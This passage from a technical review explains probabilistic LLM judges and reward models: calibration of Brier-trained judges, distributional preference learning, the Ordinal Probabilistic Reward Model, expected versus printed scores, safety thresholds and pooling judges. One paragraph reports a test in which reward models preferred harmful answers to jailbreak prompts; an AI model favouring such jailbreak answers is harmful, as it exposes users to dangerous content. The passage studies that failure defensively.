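The Brier-trained judges had the lowest squared error, but temperature scaling achieved about four fifths of their improvement over raw token probabilities for Gemma and about two thirds for Qwen. A squared error of 0.076 is still large, since it corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points. Chance variation among ten raters can explain at most 0.025 of it.

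For Gemma, temperature scaling even has the lower ECE, at 0.083 versus 0.088. This is weak evidence of which judge reports disagreement better, because the researchers computed ECE against the majority's choice. When raters split 60/40, the majority's choice counts as correct, so a judge that correctly reports 60% looks underconfident. Squared error against the raters' actual split is the better measure here.

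Training improved the verdicts themselves, which temperature scaling can't do. Going by its token probabilities, Gemma agreed with the majority on 81% of comparisons, with or without scaling, and this rose to 87% after Brier training. The trained judges were also less sensitive to the order of the responses. Before training, Qwen's token probabilities favoured the same response in both orders 65% of the time, while its stated probabilities did so 90% of the time after Brier training. The training data contained every pair in both orders, which may explain the greater consistency better than the choice of reward does.

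Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated all of the raters. Its instructions described seven personas, such as a safety advocate and someone who values concise answers, and weighted an "everyday user" four times as heavily as each of the others. The judges may therefore have learned one model's simulation of how people disagree. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 comparisons labelled by three human experts. The Brier-trained Gemma matched the human majority on 73% of them, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This is evidence that Gemma's verdicts are good, but it doesn't test the probabilities Gemma assigns.

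### Ten labels each, or ten times as many comparisons?

A developer who can afford 50,000 labels can collect ten for each of 5,000 comparisons or one for each of 50,000. Li and colleagues tried both. With ten labels per comparison, they used ordinary fine-tuning to teach the judge to write the average label as text. With one label per comparison, they trained the judge with the two rewards. The Brier-trained judges had lower squared errors than the fine-tuned ones, at 0.076 against 0.097 for Gemma and 0.089 against 0.114 for Qwen.

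This comparison changes the training method as well as the data. Fine-tuning on text treats digits as unordered tokens, so if the target is "0.7", an answer of "0.6" counts as just as wrong as "0.1". To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 comparisons with ten labels each. It improved on the untrained judge but did worse than when trained on 50,000 comparisons with one label each, so the variety of comparisons accounts for at least part of the advantage. The advice to spread labels over more comparisons assumes that extra responses are cheap to produce, which is usually true when a model writes them.

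The Brier reward also beat the log reward. Li and colleagues think the log reward's heavy penalties for confident mistakes made training less stable. The Brier reward's advantage may not hold generally, because the two rewards did about equally well over repeated runs in the forecasting experiments by Turtel and colleagues described earlier.

All of these judges chose between two responses. Li and colleagues suggest using a scoring rule for several outcomes to extend the method to rating scales, but they leave testing this to future work.

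### Considering several answers in one line of reasoning

Sampling many lines of reasoning recovers the uncertainty that a single one hides, but it costs a great deal. An alternative is to train the model to consider several answers in a single line of reasoning and state a probability for each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, did this with Qwen3-8B on medical diagnosis, questions with missing information, and programming. The model wrote three different answers with a confidence for each, and received this reward:

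reward = number of correct answers − average of (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty, averaged over the three answers.

On medical diagnosis, where several conditions can fit the symptoms, adding the Brier penalty reduced the ECE for the whole set of answers from 0.13 to 0.02. The multi-answer model used 510 tokens on average to produce three diagnoses, compared with 1,378 for three separate runs of a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. However, its first diagnosis was correct 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-answer model. In programming, the multi-answer model's first answer was correct more often than the single-answer model's, at 48% against 27%.

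Calibration was worse on the questions with missing information. The three answers included the right one for only 27% of questions, so their confidences should usually have added up to much less than 100%. But the model tended to make them add up to 100%, even after training. The ECE of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model.

A judge with a fixed scale wouldn't have that problem, because its probabilities should sum to 100%. But a judge that considered several grades might become less accurate about the most likely one, as happened with the diagnoses.

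### Correcting a judge without retraining it

Developers often use a commercial model as the judge and can't change its weights, or have only a few hundred human scores. They can leave the judge as it is and train a small statistical model on its output. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, convert the judge's written explanation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combine it with the judge's own score probabilities. For each score *s* on the scale, their multinomial version computes

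value of *s* = *w*ₛ · embedding + *a*ₛ × ln(judge's probability of *s*) + *c*ₛ

and turns these values into probabilities with the softmax function. The weights *w*ₛ, *a*ₛ and *c*ₛ come from fitting the model to human scores with the log score. If every *w*ₛ and *c*ₛ is 0 and every *a*ₛ is 1, the result is the judge's original distribution. If every *a*ₛ has some other shared value, the result is temperature scaling. The method is therefore an extension of the corrections in the previous section, with the explanation as an extra source of information.

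The experiments give some reason for caution about using such a correction for rewards. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and 2,030 human ratings of helpfulness from the HelpSteer2 dataset, the multinomial version raised the share of exactly correct scores from 30% to 42%, but the correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.22 to 0.02. The model probably learned which scores are common and predicted them for almost everything. That improves accuracy but gives a policy almost no information about which responses are better.

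A second version predicts a single score by linear regression. On human ratings of summaries, it cut the squared error of Prometheus, an open model trained for grading, from 6.3 to 2.6, but raised the correlation only from 0.317 to 0.323. The regression mainly corrected the general level and range of the scores. GRPO subtracts the group average, so a change in level has no effect on training. On HelpSteer2, the regression also improved the ordering, raising the correlation from 0.20 to 0.30. A developer should therefore check the correlation within groups of responses to the same prompt before concluding that a correction helps.

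*Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a related method that runs a judge several times and fits a light correction to the full distribution of its votes. This preserves the difference between a narrow split and a strong consensus, which a majority vote would discard.

### From preferences to distributions

Reward models usually learn from preferences. Someone sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one, and the dataset records them as "chosen" and "rejected". The standard way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a single reward, *r*, and assumes that

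P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ)

where σ is the logistic function. If A has a reward of 3 and B has a reward of 2, people should prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what this model learns when people choose for different reasons that the dataset doesn't record, which they call hidden context. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and its developer asks users whether they want information about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who are eligible for a grant and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of users would choose a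 response without the information, so the reward model learns to penalize it.

The researchers prove that, with enough data, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average chance of being preferred to another response. This ranking matches a voting rule called the Borda count and ignores how strongly people feel. They also prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank responses by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

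Their proposal is to give each response a distribution of rewards instead of one number. In the simplest version, each distribution is a normal curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μᴀ − μʙ) / √(σᴀ² + σʙ²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A second version uses a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Later researchers have built on both ideas, and a later section covers Gaussian and quantile reward models.

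Comparisons can reveal how much people's ratings vary because a divisive response has a different pattern of wins and losses from one that everyone rates the same. For example, everyone gives response A from the opening section a 3, while half of people give response B a 1 and half give it a 5. A always beats a response that everyone rates 2 and always loses to one that everyone rates 4. B beats each of them half the time.

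Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They measured what share of the variation in rewards came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. For the normal-curve version, this share was 89% when the model trained only on helpfulness choices, 77% when it trained only on harmlessness choices, and 53% when it trained on both. The spread therefore reflected the conflict between the two criteria, even though nobody had labelled it.

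The spread also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of choices preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25% of the jailbreak prompts. The version with separate scores did so for 32% when the researchers used the mean of its distribution, but for 13% when they used its first percentile, a very pessimistic estimate. With either measure, it picked the more helpful response on harmless prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model. The researchers tested only the reward models' preferences and didn't train a policy on them.

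### The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to the token probabilities of a language model. The model reads a prompt, a response and grading criteria, and its token probabilities give a score distribution from 1 to 9. The researchers call it the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, or OPRM. Training maximizes the probability that a score drawn from the chosen response's distribution is higher than one drawn independently from the rejected response's distribution:

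P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ P(chosen scores *k*) × P(rejected scores less than *k*)

The sum is over all scores *k*. Suppose the chosen response has a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, and the rejected one has a 50% chance of a 3 and 50% of a 4. The chosen response can't win with a 3, wins half the time with a 4, and always wins with a 5. Its total chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 60%, and the training penalty is −ln 0.6, or 0.51.

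The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the continuous version of this formula. Suppose each response's score is its reward *r* plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. The difference between two such scores follows a logistic distribution centred on *r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ, and the chance that it is above zero is exactly σ(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ). Bradley–Terry thus assumes that every response's score distribution has the same shape and width, so it can't represent B as more divisive than A.

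The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on about 130,000 preference pairs and used the expected score as the reward. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o and 69.9% for a 27-billion-parameter judge from DeepSeek. These models differ in many ways besides the training penalty, so a fairer test is to train the same Qwen model on the same data with the Bradley–Terry penalty. That change lowered its results by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points, so the distributional penalty seems to improve ranking slightly.

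### What comparisons leave undetermined

Better rankings don't show that the distributions are right. The paper suggests that a wide distribution indicates low confidence and that one with several peaks can capture disagreement among raters. But its experiments test only rankings and broad quality levels, not whether the spread matches how much people's ratings differ. There are several reasons to doubt that it would.

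One comparison determines very little. If 75% of people prefer one response to another, all of these pairs of distributions fit equally well:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | P(chosen beats rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on 4, 25% on 2 | All on 3 | 75% |
| 75% on 5, 25% on 1 | All on 3 | 75% |
| All on 3 | 75% on 2, 25% on 4 | 75% |

The chosen response's score is moderately uncertain in the first row, very uncertain in the second and completely certain in the third. Comparisons with other responses can rule out some of these possibilities, as the example of A and B showed, but a training set rarely contains many comparisons of the same response, so the model has to generalize from similar responses.

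Even unlimited comparisons can't determine the distances between scores. Suppose a judge never uses 1 or 5, and we change all its 2s to 1s and all its 4s to 5s. Every response still beats every other as often as before, so the training penalty is unchanged. But the standard deviation of the chosen response's scores in the first row doubles.

The penalty also pushes scores towards the ends of the scale. Moving a little of the chosen response's probability from *k* to *k* + 1 raises its chance of winning by that amount times the rejected response's probability of scoring *k*, so the change can help but never hurt. The same is true of moving the rejected response's probability downwards. The researchers regard this as an advantage because it separates good responses from bad ones, but it is a drawback for calibration. If a slightly better response always wins, the penalty doesn't favour scores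 of 6 and 5 over 9 and 1. The only restraint comes from similar responses that win some comparisons and lose others.

OPRM doesn't count a tie as a win for either response, which creates another distortion. Suppose two responses are equally mediocre, the judge can't tell them apart, and each is chosen half the time. If the judge puts all its probability on 5 for both, neither can beat the other, and the penalty is infinite. If the two distributions must be identical, the penalty is lowest when the judge spreads probability evenly over all nine scores, which gives each response a 44% chance of beating the other. The judge thus learns to report great uncertainty about two responses that everyone would rate 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by counting a tie as half a win, so that any two identical distributions give 50%. But all such pairs then get the same penalty, so training doesn't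 favor the correct one.

Finally, both methods draw the two scores independently, whereas a real rater applies the same taste to both responses. For example, if readers compared the poem that half of them rate 1 and half rate 5 with a copy that contains a spelling mistake, nearly all would prefer the clean copy, whether or not they like the poem. But if both copies' score distributions are split evenly between 1 and 5, OPRM's formula gives the clean copy only a 25% chance of winning. To fit the readers' choices, the model has to move the two distributions apart, so training would penalize it more for reporting their disagreement accurately.

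### Adding labels for absolute quality

Some of these problems arise because the scale has no fixed points. To supply them, OPRM labels each response as bad, normal or good, and assigns these levels to scores of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. In the first version, the penalty counts only outcomes in which both scores fall in the correct ranges and the chosen response scores higher. When the chosen response is good and the other is bad, any score from 7 to 9 beats any score from 1 to 3, so a 9 earns no lower penalty than a 7. The final version, Region Flooding Tuning, widens the set of outcomes that count, so that a larger gap between the two scores again earns a lower penalty.

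This training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PPE questions with known answers from 66.1% to 67.3%, but its average over all four benchmarks fell from 74.2% to 73.9%. Its predictions of quality levels improved much more. The researchers added up the probability in each of the three ranges and compared it with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The ECE fell from 0.106 to 0.052, and accuracy in choosing the level rose from 81% to 91%. GPT-4o had also produced most of the quality labels for training, so part of the improvement may come from matching GPT-4o's standards more closely.

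The researchers attribute the mixed benchmark results to these rough automatic labels. The improvement was more consistent in their experiment on role-play conversations labeled by six human experts. When they trained on those conversations and an equal amount of ordinary preference data, the average over four measures rose from 68.1% to 70.2%.

Quality labels give the judge a target for the level of its scores but not for their spread. In the role-play data, the researchers kept a label only if at least two experts agreed on it, and recorded only the agreed level. A judge trained on this data can learn that a response belongs between 7 and 9, but not that a third expert thought it was bad.

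## What is lost when a distribution is reduced to one number?

The most probable score is a poor summary of a judge's distribution, mainly because it produces many ties. The expected score breaks most of those ties correctly, and it is enough when a policy only has to maximize its average reward. But a developer needs the rest of the distribution to set a safety threshold, avoid risk, combine judges of unequal confidence, or decide which responses to check.

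### Ties in the printed score

Wang and colleagues found that the mean of a judge's distribution was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. They tested four judges (GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B) on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs of responses and on 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. The judges had to identify the better response in each pair, with one point for a correct choice and half a point for a tie. They scored each response separately, scored both in one output, or just named the better one, each with and without writing a short explanation first. The 120 comparisons count RewardBench's four categories separately.

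The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9.

| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Mode, without reasoning | Mean, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

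Removing the reasoning raised the mean's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average and the mode's by only 1.4. This fits the earlier finding that a single line of reasoning narrows the distribution, which leaves little difference between the mean and the mode. Removing reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy, though. When the three smaller judges had to name the better response directly, they were more accurate on RewardBench if they wrote an explanation first.

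Almost all of the mean's advantage over the mode, the most probable score, comes from ties. When the models judged without reasoning, the mode was the same for both responses in 17% of RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. A tie counts as half correct, but on those pairs the mean picked the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. Using the mean to break ties therefore adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 percentage points, to GPT-4o's accuracy and about 6.7 points to Llama's. The mean's total advantage was 4.0 points for GPT-4o and 7.1 for Llama. On the remaining pairs, the mean and the mode were about equally accurate.

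Even on a finer scale, from 1 to 99, the mode still tied on 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama, probably because the judges tend to give round numbers. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole number worked much better. On the same scale, it tied on only 3% of pairs for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama, with accuracies of 86.5% and 78.5% respectively. A developer who needs whole-number grades can therefore get most of the benefit of the mean by rounding it.

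Ties could do more harm in training than on a benchmark, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of identical scores. Using the mean can break ties, but it broke about 30% of them the wrong way, and training code that divides by the standard deviation would magnify those errors. Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy, so their results don't show whether the extra signal outweighs the extra errors.

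All four judges date from 2024. Liu and colleagues provide newer evidence from six small judges, including Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. In most of their runs, the expected score correlated better with human ratings than the most probable score did. However, their prompts asked for only a score, which favours the expected score. When a judge reasons at length, its expected score after one trace should be almost the same as the score it prints. Such judges can still produce many ties, as Son and colleagues found with Qwen3 judges, but breaking those ties takes several runs.

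### Judges that contradict their own scores

A judge may give two responses a 4 each, yet prefer one when it compares them directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes such conflicts mainly to the information that whole-number scores discard. Suppose a judge puts 90% probability on a 4 and 10% on a 5 for one response, and 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 for another. It outputs a 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.1 and 4.4.

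Their method, also called TrustJudge, has the judge grade on a 100-point scale, rescales the probabilities of the score tokens, and converts the expected score back to the original scale. The researchers compared it with the printed score and with a version of G-Eval's expected score that omits the rescaling. For about 10,800 pairs of responses, the table shows how often each score conflicted with the same judge's direct comparison of the pair.

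| Judge | Printed score | G-Eval's expected score | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from using an expected score. TrustJudge's additions help a little, but only for some kinds of task. Across eight task categories, TrustJudge had the fewest conflicts in coding, reasoning and writing, G-Eval's version had the fewest in four others, and the printed score was narrowly ahead in mathematics.

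This measure also favours any method that avoids ties. If the direct comparison has a winner, equal scores always count as a conflict, so breaking ties with a coin toss would remove half of those conflicts, though it would also create new ones where the direct comparison was a tie. TrustJudge's effect on accuracy was much smaller. On the five-point scale, its score was closer than the printed score to a human-checked grade 52% of the time for Llama-3.1-70B and 50% for GPT-4o.

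Wang, Song and colleagues prove that the mean can separate distributions that share a mode, as in the example of 4.1 and 4.4. Distributions with different modes can also share a mean. Response A from the opening section has all its probability on 3, and response B is split evenly between 1 and 5, so both have a mean of 3.

### When the expected score is enough

The strongest argument for the expected score is that a policy trained to maximize its average reward has no use for anything else. Suppose the policy writes response *y* with probability π(*y*), and the judge's distribution gives each score *s* a probability P(*s* | *y*). The average reward is

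Σ π(*y*) Σ *s* P(*s* | *y*) = Σ π(*y*) × (expected score of *y*)

where the outer sums are over all responses. The spread doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If two judges give every response the same expected score, they rank all possible policies identically, even if one judge is certain about everything and the other about nothing. In GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, each answer's average advantage also depends only on the expected scores. A developer who replaces sampled scores with expected scores therefore removes noise without changing what the policy learns on average.

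This argument assumes that every step on the five-point scale is worth the same, so moving from 1 to 2 adds as much value as moving from 4 to 5. If a 1 means dangerous medical advice, a developer might value it at −20 instead of 1. The average value of A is still 3, but the average value of B falls to −7.5. Training still needs only one number per response, but the developer has to calculate it from the distribution, because both responses have a mean score of 3.

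The argument also depends on the grade being used only as a reward. A developer may want to use it to block some responses, combine it with another judge's grade, or decide whether to check a response before assigning a reward.

### Thresholds and vetoes

Suppose A and B are answers to a medical question, and the judge grades their safety from 1 to 5, where 1 means the answer could injure someone. A system that releases every answer with an expected score of at least 3 would release both, even though half of all answers like B would be dangerous.

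The relevant quantity is the probability of a 1. If a safe answer brings a benefit of 1 unit and a dangerous one does 19 units of harm, releasing an answer with a probability *p* of being dangerous is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 19

which means that *p* must be below 5%. The probability is 0% for A and 50% for B, so the system should release only A.

Raising the threshold on the expected score doesn't solve the problem. An answer with a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 1 has an expected score of 3.7. A threshold of 3.5 would accept it and reject A, which has no chance of being dangerous.

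Whether a response passes a score threshold also depends on the grading scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on 13 numerical ranges, then converted the scores to a 0–100 range. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average converted score was 97.4 with a 0–5 scale and 93.3 with a 0–10 scale. On IFEval, which tests whether a response follows explicit instructions, switching between these scales moved 20% of the converted scores by more than 10 points. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. A shift that affects every answer in a group equally cancels out in GRPO, but it can change which answers pass a fixed threshold.

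A threshold on a probability is reliable only if the probability is calibrated. If the judge gives a set of answers a 2% chance of being dangerous, but 10% of them are dangerous, a 5% limit will let them all through.

Some rules require more than a full distribution for each criterion. Suppose a response must be both accurate and safe, and the judge gives it an 80% chance of meeting each criterion. If failures on the two are independent, the chance of meeting both is 64%. It rises to 80% if the failures always occur together and falls to 60% if they never do. The developer would have to ask the judge directly for the probability that the response meets both.

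### Risk aversion

A developer may prefer A to B without having a cut-off in mind. Wang and colleagues tested a "risk-averse mean", which subtracts a measure of downside risk from the expected score. To calculate this measure, they square each score's shortfall below the mean, using zero for scores above the mean, then average the squares and take the square root. For B the result is √(0.5 × 2²), or about 1.4, so B's score falls from 3 to about 1.6 while A's stays at 3.

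The benefit was small. Without reasoning, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gained 0.2 percentage points and Llama lost 0.1. When the judges reasoned first, the two summaries were equally accurate on RewardBench, as expected with such narrow distributions.

These benchmarks mostly compare responses on overall quality, so they may understate the value of caution. In the jailbreak test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a pessimistic summary of the distribution made a much bigger difference. A later section covers whether penalizing variance also helps during training.

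### Combining verdicts

Developers often have a judge compare two responses twice, once in each order, because many judges favour a response based on its position. Suppose a judge gives response X a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other. If the developer takes only a verdict from each run, X wins one and loses the other, so the result is a tie. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives X a 65% chance of being better.

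Wang and colleagues found that this could matter a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B reasoned and then chose among "better", "worse" and "tie". Its accuracy on RewardBench was 57% when the researchers combined the verdicts from two runs, and 73% when they averaged the two distributions before taking the most probable verdict. For GPT-4o, which contradicts itself less often, the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. Even for Llama, reducing each run to an average preference and then combining the two averages was just as accurate as using the full distributions, because an average preserves how strongly the judge leaned.

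TrustJudge adds the probabilities from the two orders in a similar way. Under the original procedure, which records a tie whenever the two verdicts differ, Llama-3.1-70B's preferences were contradictory in 15.2% of sets of five responses. For example, it might prefer X to Y and Y to Z but not X to Z. Adding the probabilities reduced this to 4.4%. Agreement with the human-checked preferences improved less, from 80.4% to 81.6%.

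### Combining judges of unequal confidence

Averaging judges' expected scores loses information when the judges differ in how certain they are. Suppose one judge is fairly sure that a response deserves a 5. It puts 87% on 5, 10% on 4 and 1% on each lower score, for an expected score of 4.8. A second judge has an expected score of 3, either because it is completely uncertain and puts 20% on every score, or because it is confident and puts 96% on 3 and 1% on each of the others. The two judges' expected scores average 3.9 in both cases.

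Log pooling does distinguish these cases. For each score, it raises each judge's probability to a power equal to that judge's weight, multiplies the results, and then rescales the products to sum to one. With a weight of one half for each judge, the pooled expected score is 4.2 when the second judge spreads its probability evenly and 3.8 when it is confident. An even spread favors no score, so it pulls the result away from 5 less strongly.

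Liu and colleagues' system, JudgeMoE, pools the distributions of six small judges in this way. A small neural network, trained on human scores, uses the judges' distributions to set each judge's weight for each response. The system then sharpens the pooled distribution slightly and takes its expected score.

Across ten conditions, each of which paired a dataset with a rating scale, the system's average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for pooling with equal weights. The difference of 0.079 is statistically significant, but it measures the value of learned weights rather than the value of keeping distributions, because both methods pool whole distributions.

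The comparison with the best single judge, which averaged 0.341, was inconclusive: the 95% confidence interval for JudgeMoE's advantage ran from −0.007 to 0.088. This baseline is demanding because it uses whichever judge was best under each condition, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. When the researchers added six more conditions, the average advantage over all 16 was 0.039 and statistically significant. But one larger judge may be a better choice than six small ones. On the four conditions where Liu and colleagues compared them, DeepSeek-V3.2 alone averaged 0.571 and JudgeMoE 0.497, even though they estimate that the six-judge pool needs about 40% more computing.

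The earlier experiment varied only the information the system received from each judge, so its full results are a better measure of what distributions add.

| Information from each judge | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Printed score | 0.263 |
| Expected score | 0.310 |
| Printed and expected scores | 0.367 |
| Summaries of the distribution, such as its entropy | 0.378 |

Adding the printed score to the expected score raised the correlation by 0.057, so the expected score alone clearly loses useful information. Together, the two numbers partly reveal the distribution's shape. If a judge prints a 4 but has an expected score of 3.4, much of its remaining probability must be on low scores. Adding further summaries of the distribution raised the correlation by only another 0.011, which could be chance (*p* = 0.08). For this system, two numbers from each judge were therefore nearly as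 useful as a fuller description of the distribution.

Log pooling also lets one bad judge override several good ones. Suppose five judges each give a 4 twice the probability of a 2. With equal weights, these ratios multiply to 2⁵, or 32 to 1 in favour of the 4. If a sixth judge gives a 2 fifty times the probability of a 4, the pooled distribution favours the 2. Averaging the probabilities is less vulnerable to a bad judge, because one judge in six can change the average probability of any score by at most a sixth.

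Something like this happened when the judges graded translations from 1 to 5. The equal-weight pool had a correlation of 0.002 with human ratings, while the best single judge had 0.141. One judge's scores tended to fall as human ratings rose, but dropping that judge raised the pool's correlation only to 0.039. Reducing the pool to two judges and retraining the network raised it to 0.165.

Shared mistakes limit any method of combining judges. If *m* judges have equally large errors and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their scores leaves this share of a single judge's error variance:

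ρ + (1 − ρ) / *m*

The average correlation among the six judges was 0.78, so the formula gives 0.82. Averaging the six judges therefore removes only 18% of the error variance, and averaging could remove at most 22% however many similar judges were added.

### Deciding what to check

The spread can also show where more information would be useful. Suppose a system has to deliver either A or B to a user. Without a check, the average score is 3 whichever it chooses. If the system can first check B's true score, it delivers B when the score is 5, which happens half the time, and A when B's score is 1. The average score is then (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, so the check is worth up to one point. Checking A is worth nothing, because the judge gives it a 3 with certainty.

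In general, the value of a check is

(average score of the best choice after the check) − (best average score without it)

The expected scores determine only the second term. Estimating the first requires the possible results of the check and the probability of each. The check might be a unit test, a web search, a second judge or a human reviewer (covered in a later section).

This works only if the check can settle the question and the judge's distribution is roughly right. No check can settle it for the poem that divides its readers. The spread of an ordinary judge's distribution also only weakly predicts where people disagree. Wang and colleagues compared the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distributions with that of several people's ratings on 1,000 responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset. The rank correlation was 0.36 for ratings of correctness, 0.24 for helpfulness, and about zero for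 complexity and verbosity.

### Comparing whole distributions

A developer could avoid the mean altogether and compare two responses by the chance that a score drawn from one distribution is higher than a score drawn from the other. The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model uses this chance in training. But such comparisons can run in a circle. Suppose a judge puts a third of its probability on each of three scores, on a scale from 1 to 9:

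| Response | Equally likely scores | Expected score | Beats | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | Q | 5/9 |
| Q | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | R | 5/9 |
| R | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | P | 5/9 |

P wins five of the nine equally likely combinations with Q because its 9 beats all three of Q's scores, while its 2 and 4 each beat only Q's 1. The other two rows work the same way. No set of rewards can reproduce these results, because P's reward would have to exceed Q's, Q's would have to exceed R's, and R's would have to exceed P's.

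Scoring each response by its average chance of beating the others in its group produces a single number, but that number depends on the group. In a group of P, Q and R, each response averages 50%. If the policy writes R twice and ties count as half a win, Q averages 51.9%, R 50% and P 48.1%. P then gets a lower reward than Q, although P is more likely to beat Q in a direct comparison.

The chance of winning also leaves out the margin. A response with a 60% chance of scoring 5 and a 40% chance of scoring 1 beats one that always scores 4 more often than not, but its expected score is only 3.4.

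Circles like this seem to be rare in practice. Wang and colleagues found that comparing distributions this way broke transitivity in at most 0.6% of the sets of three MT-Bench responses they checked. Direct comparisons broke it far more often, in 2.6% of sets for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama-3.1-8B when the judges reasoned first. But comparing distributions was no more accurate than comparing mean scores at identifying the better response. On RewardBench, without reasoning, comparing distributions was right 87.8% of the time for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama, while comparing means was right 88.0% and 79.3% of the time.

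## Does a distributional reward train a better policy?

There are good reasons to expect a judge's expected score to train a policy somewhat better than its printed score, but the main training trials don't test this directly. In the most careful trial, a small model trained on mathematics with a judge's probabilities as its reward did about as well as one rewarded using the answer key. But both judges reported probabilities, so the trial doesn't show how much worse a printed verdict would have done.

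### Sampled, most probable and expected scores

In an example from the previous section, a judge puts 90% on a 4 and 10% on a 5 for one response, and 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 for a better one. The developer can reward each response with its most probable score, a score drawn at random from the distribution, or the expected score. The table shows how much more reward the better response gets with each method.

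| Reward | Lead of the better response |
|---|---|
| Most probable score | always 0 |
| Sampled score | +1 in 36% of cases, 0 in 58%, −1 in 6% |
| Expected score | always +0.3 |

If the reward is the most probable score, the policy can't learn anything from this pair, however often it comes up. The sampled score is unbiased, because its average lead is also 0.3, but any one draw is noisy. For response B from the opening section, a sampled score has a variance of 4, or 4/*n* after averaging *n* runs, while the expected score has no sampling noise.

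Noise does harm when it gives a good answer a negative advantage. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derive the chance that an answer's advantage has the right sign:

P(right sign) = Φ(*d* / (σ√(1 − 1/*G*)))

Here *d* is the distance between the answer's true score and the group's average, σ is the standard deviation of the judge's errors, *G* is the number of answers in the group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, like B's scores, and the group has eight answers, an answer whose true score is one point above the average gets a positive advantage 70% of the time. Averaging four runs of the judge raises this to 86%, and averaging 16 raises it to 98%. The formula assumes independent, normally distributed errors, which is only roughly true of whole-number scores.

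If the training code doesn't divide by the standard deviation, sampling noise averages out over many groups, so wrong signs slow training more than they misdirect it. Using the expected score should therefore save training steps, but only a few if the answers in a group differ by much more than the judge's repeated scores for the same answer.

Rubrics with many criteria also leave less noise to remove. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) describes a common set-up in which the judge samples "True" or "False" for each criterion, and the answer receives that criterion's weight for a "True" verdict. If the probability of "True" is 70%, a reward based on one criterion has a standard deviation of 0.46. With ten equally weighted criteria, each with that probability and an independent verdict, the standard deviation falls to 0.14. The judge already computes these probabilities to sample its verdicts,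 so a developer with access to token probabilities could multiply each criterion's weight by its probability of "True" and remove the remaining noise without running the judge again.

### Errors that cancel within a group

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so an error that raises every score in a group equally has no effect. If a judge halves all the differences between answers, the advantages halve too, which has the same effect as a lower learning rate. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes that effect.

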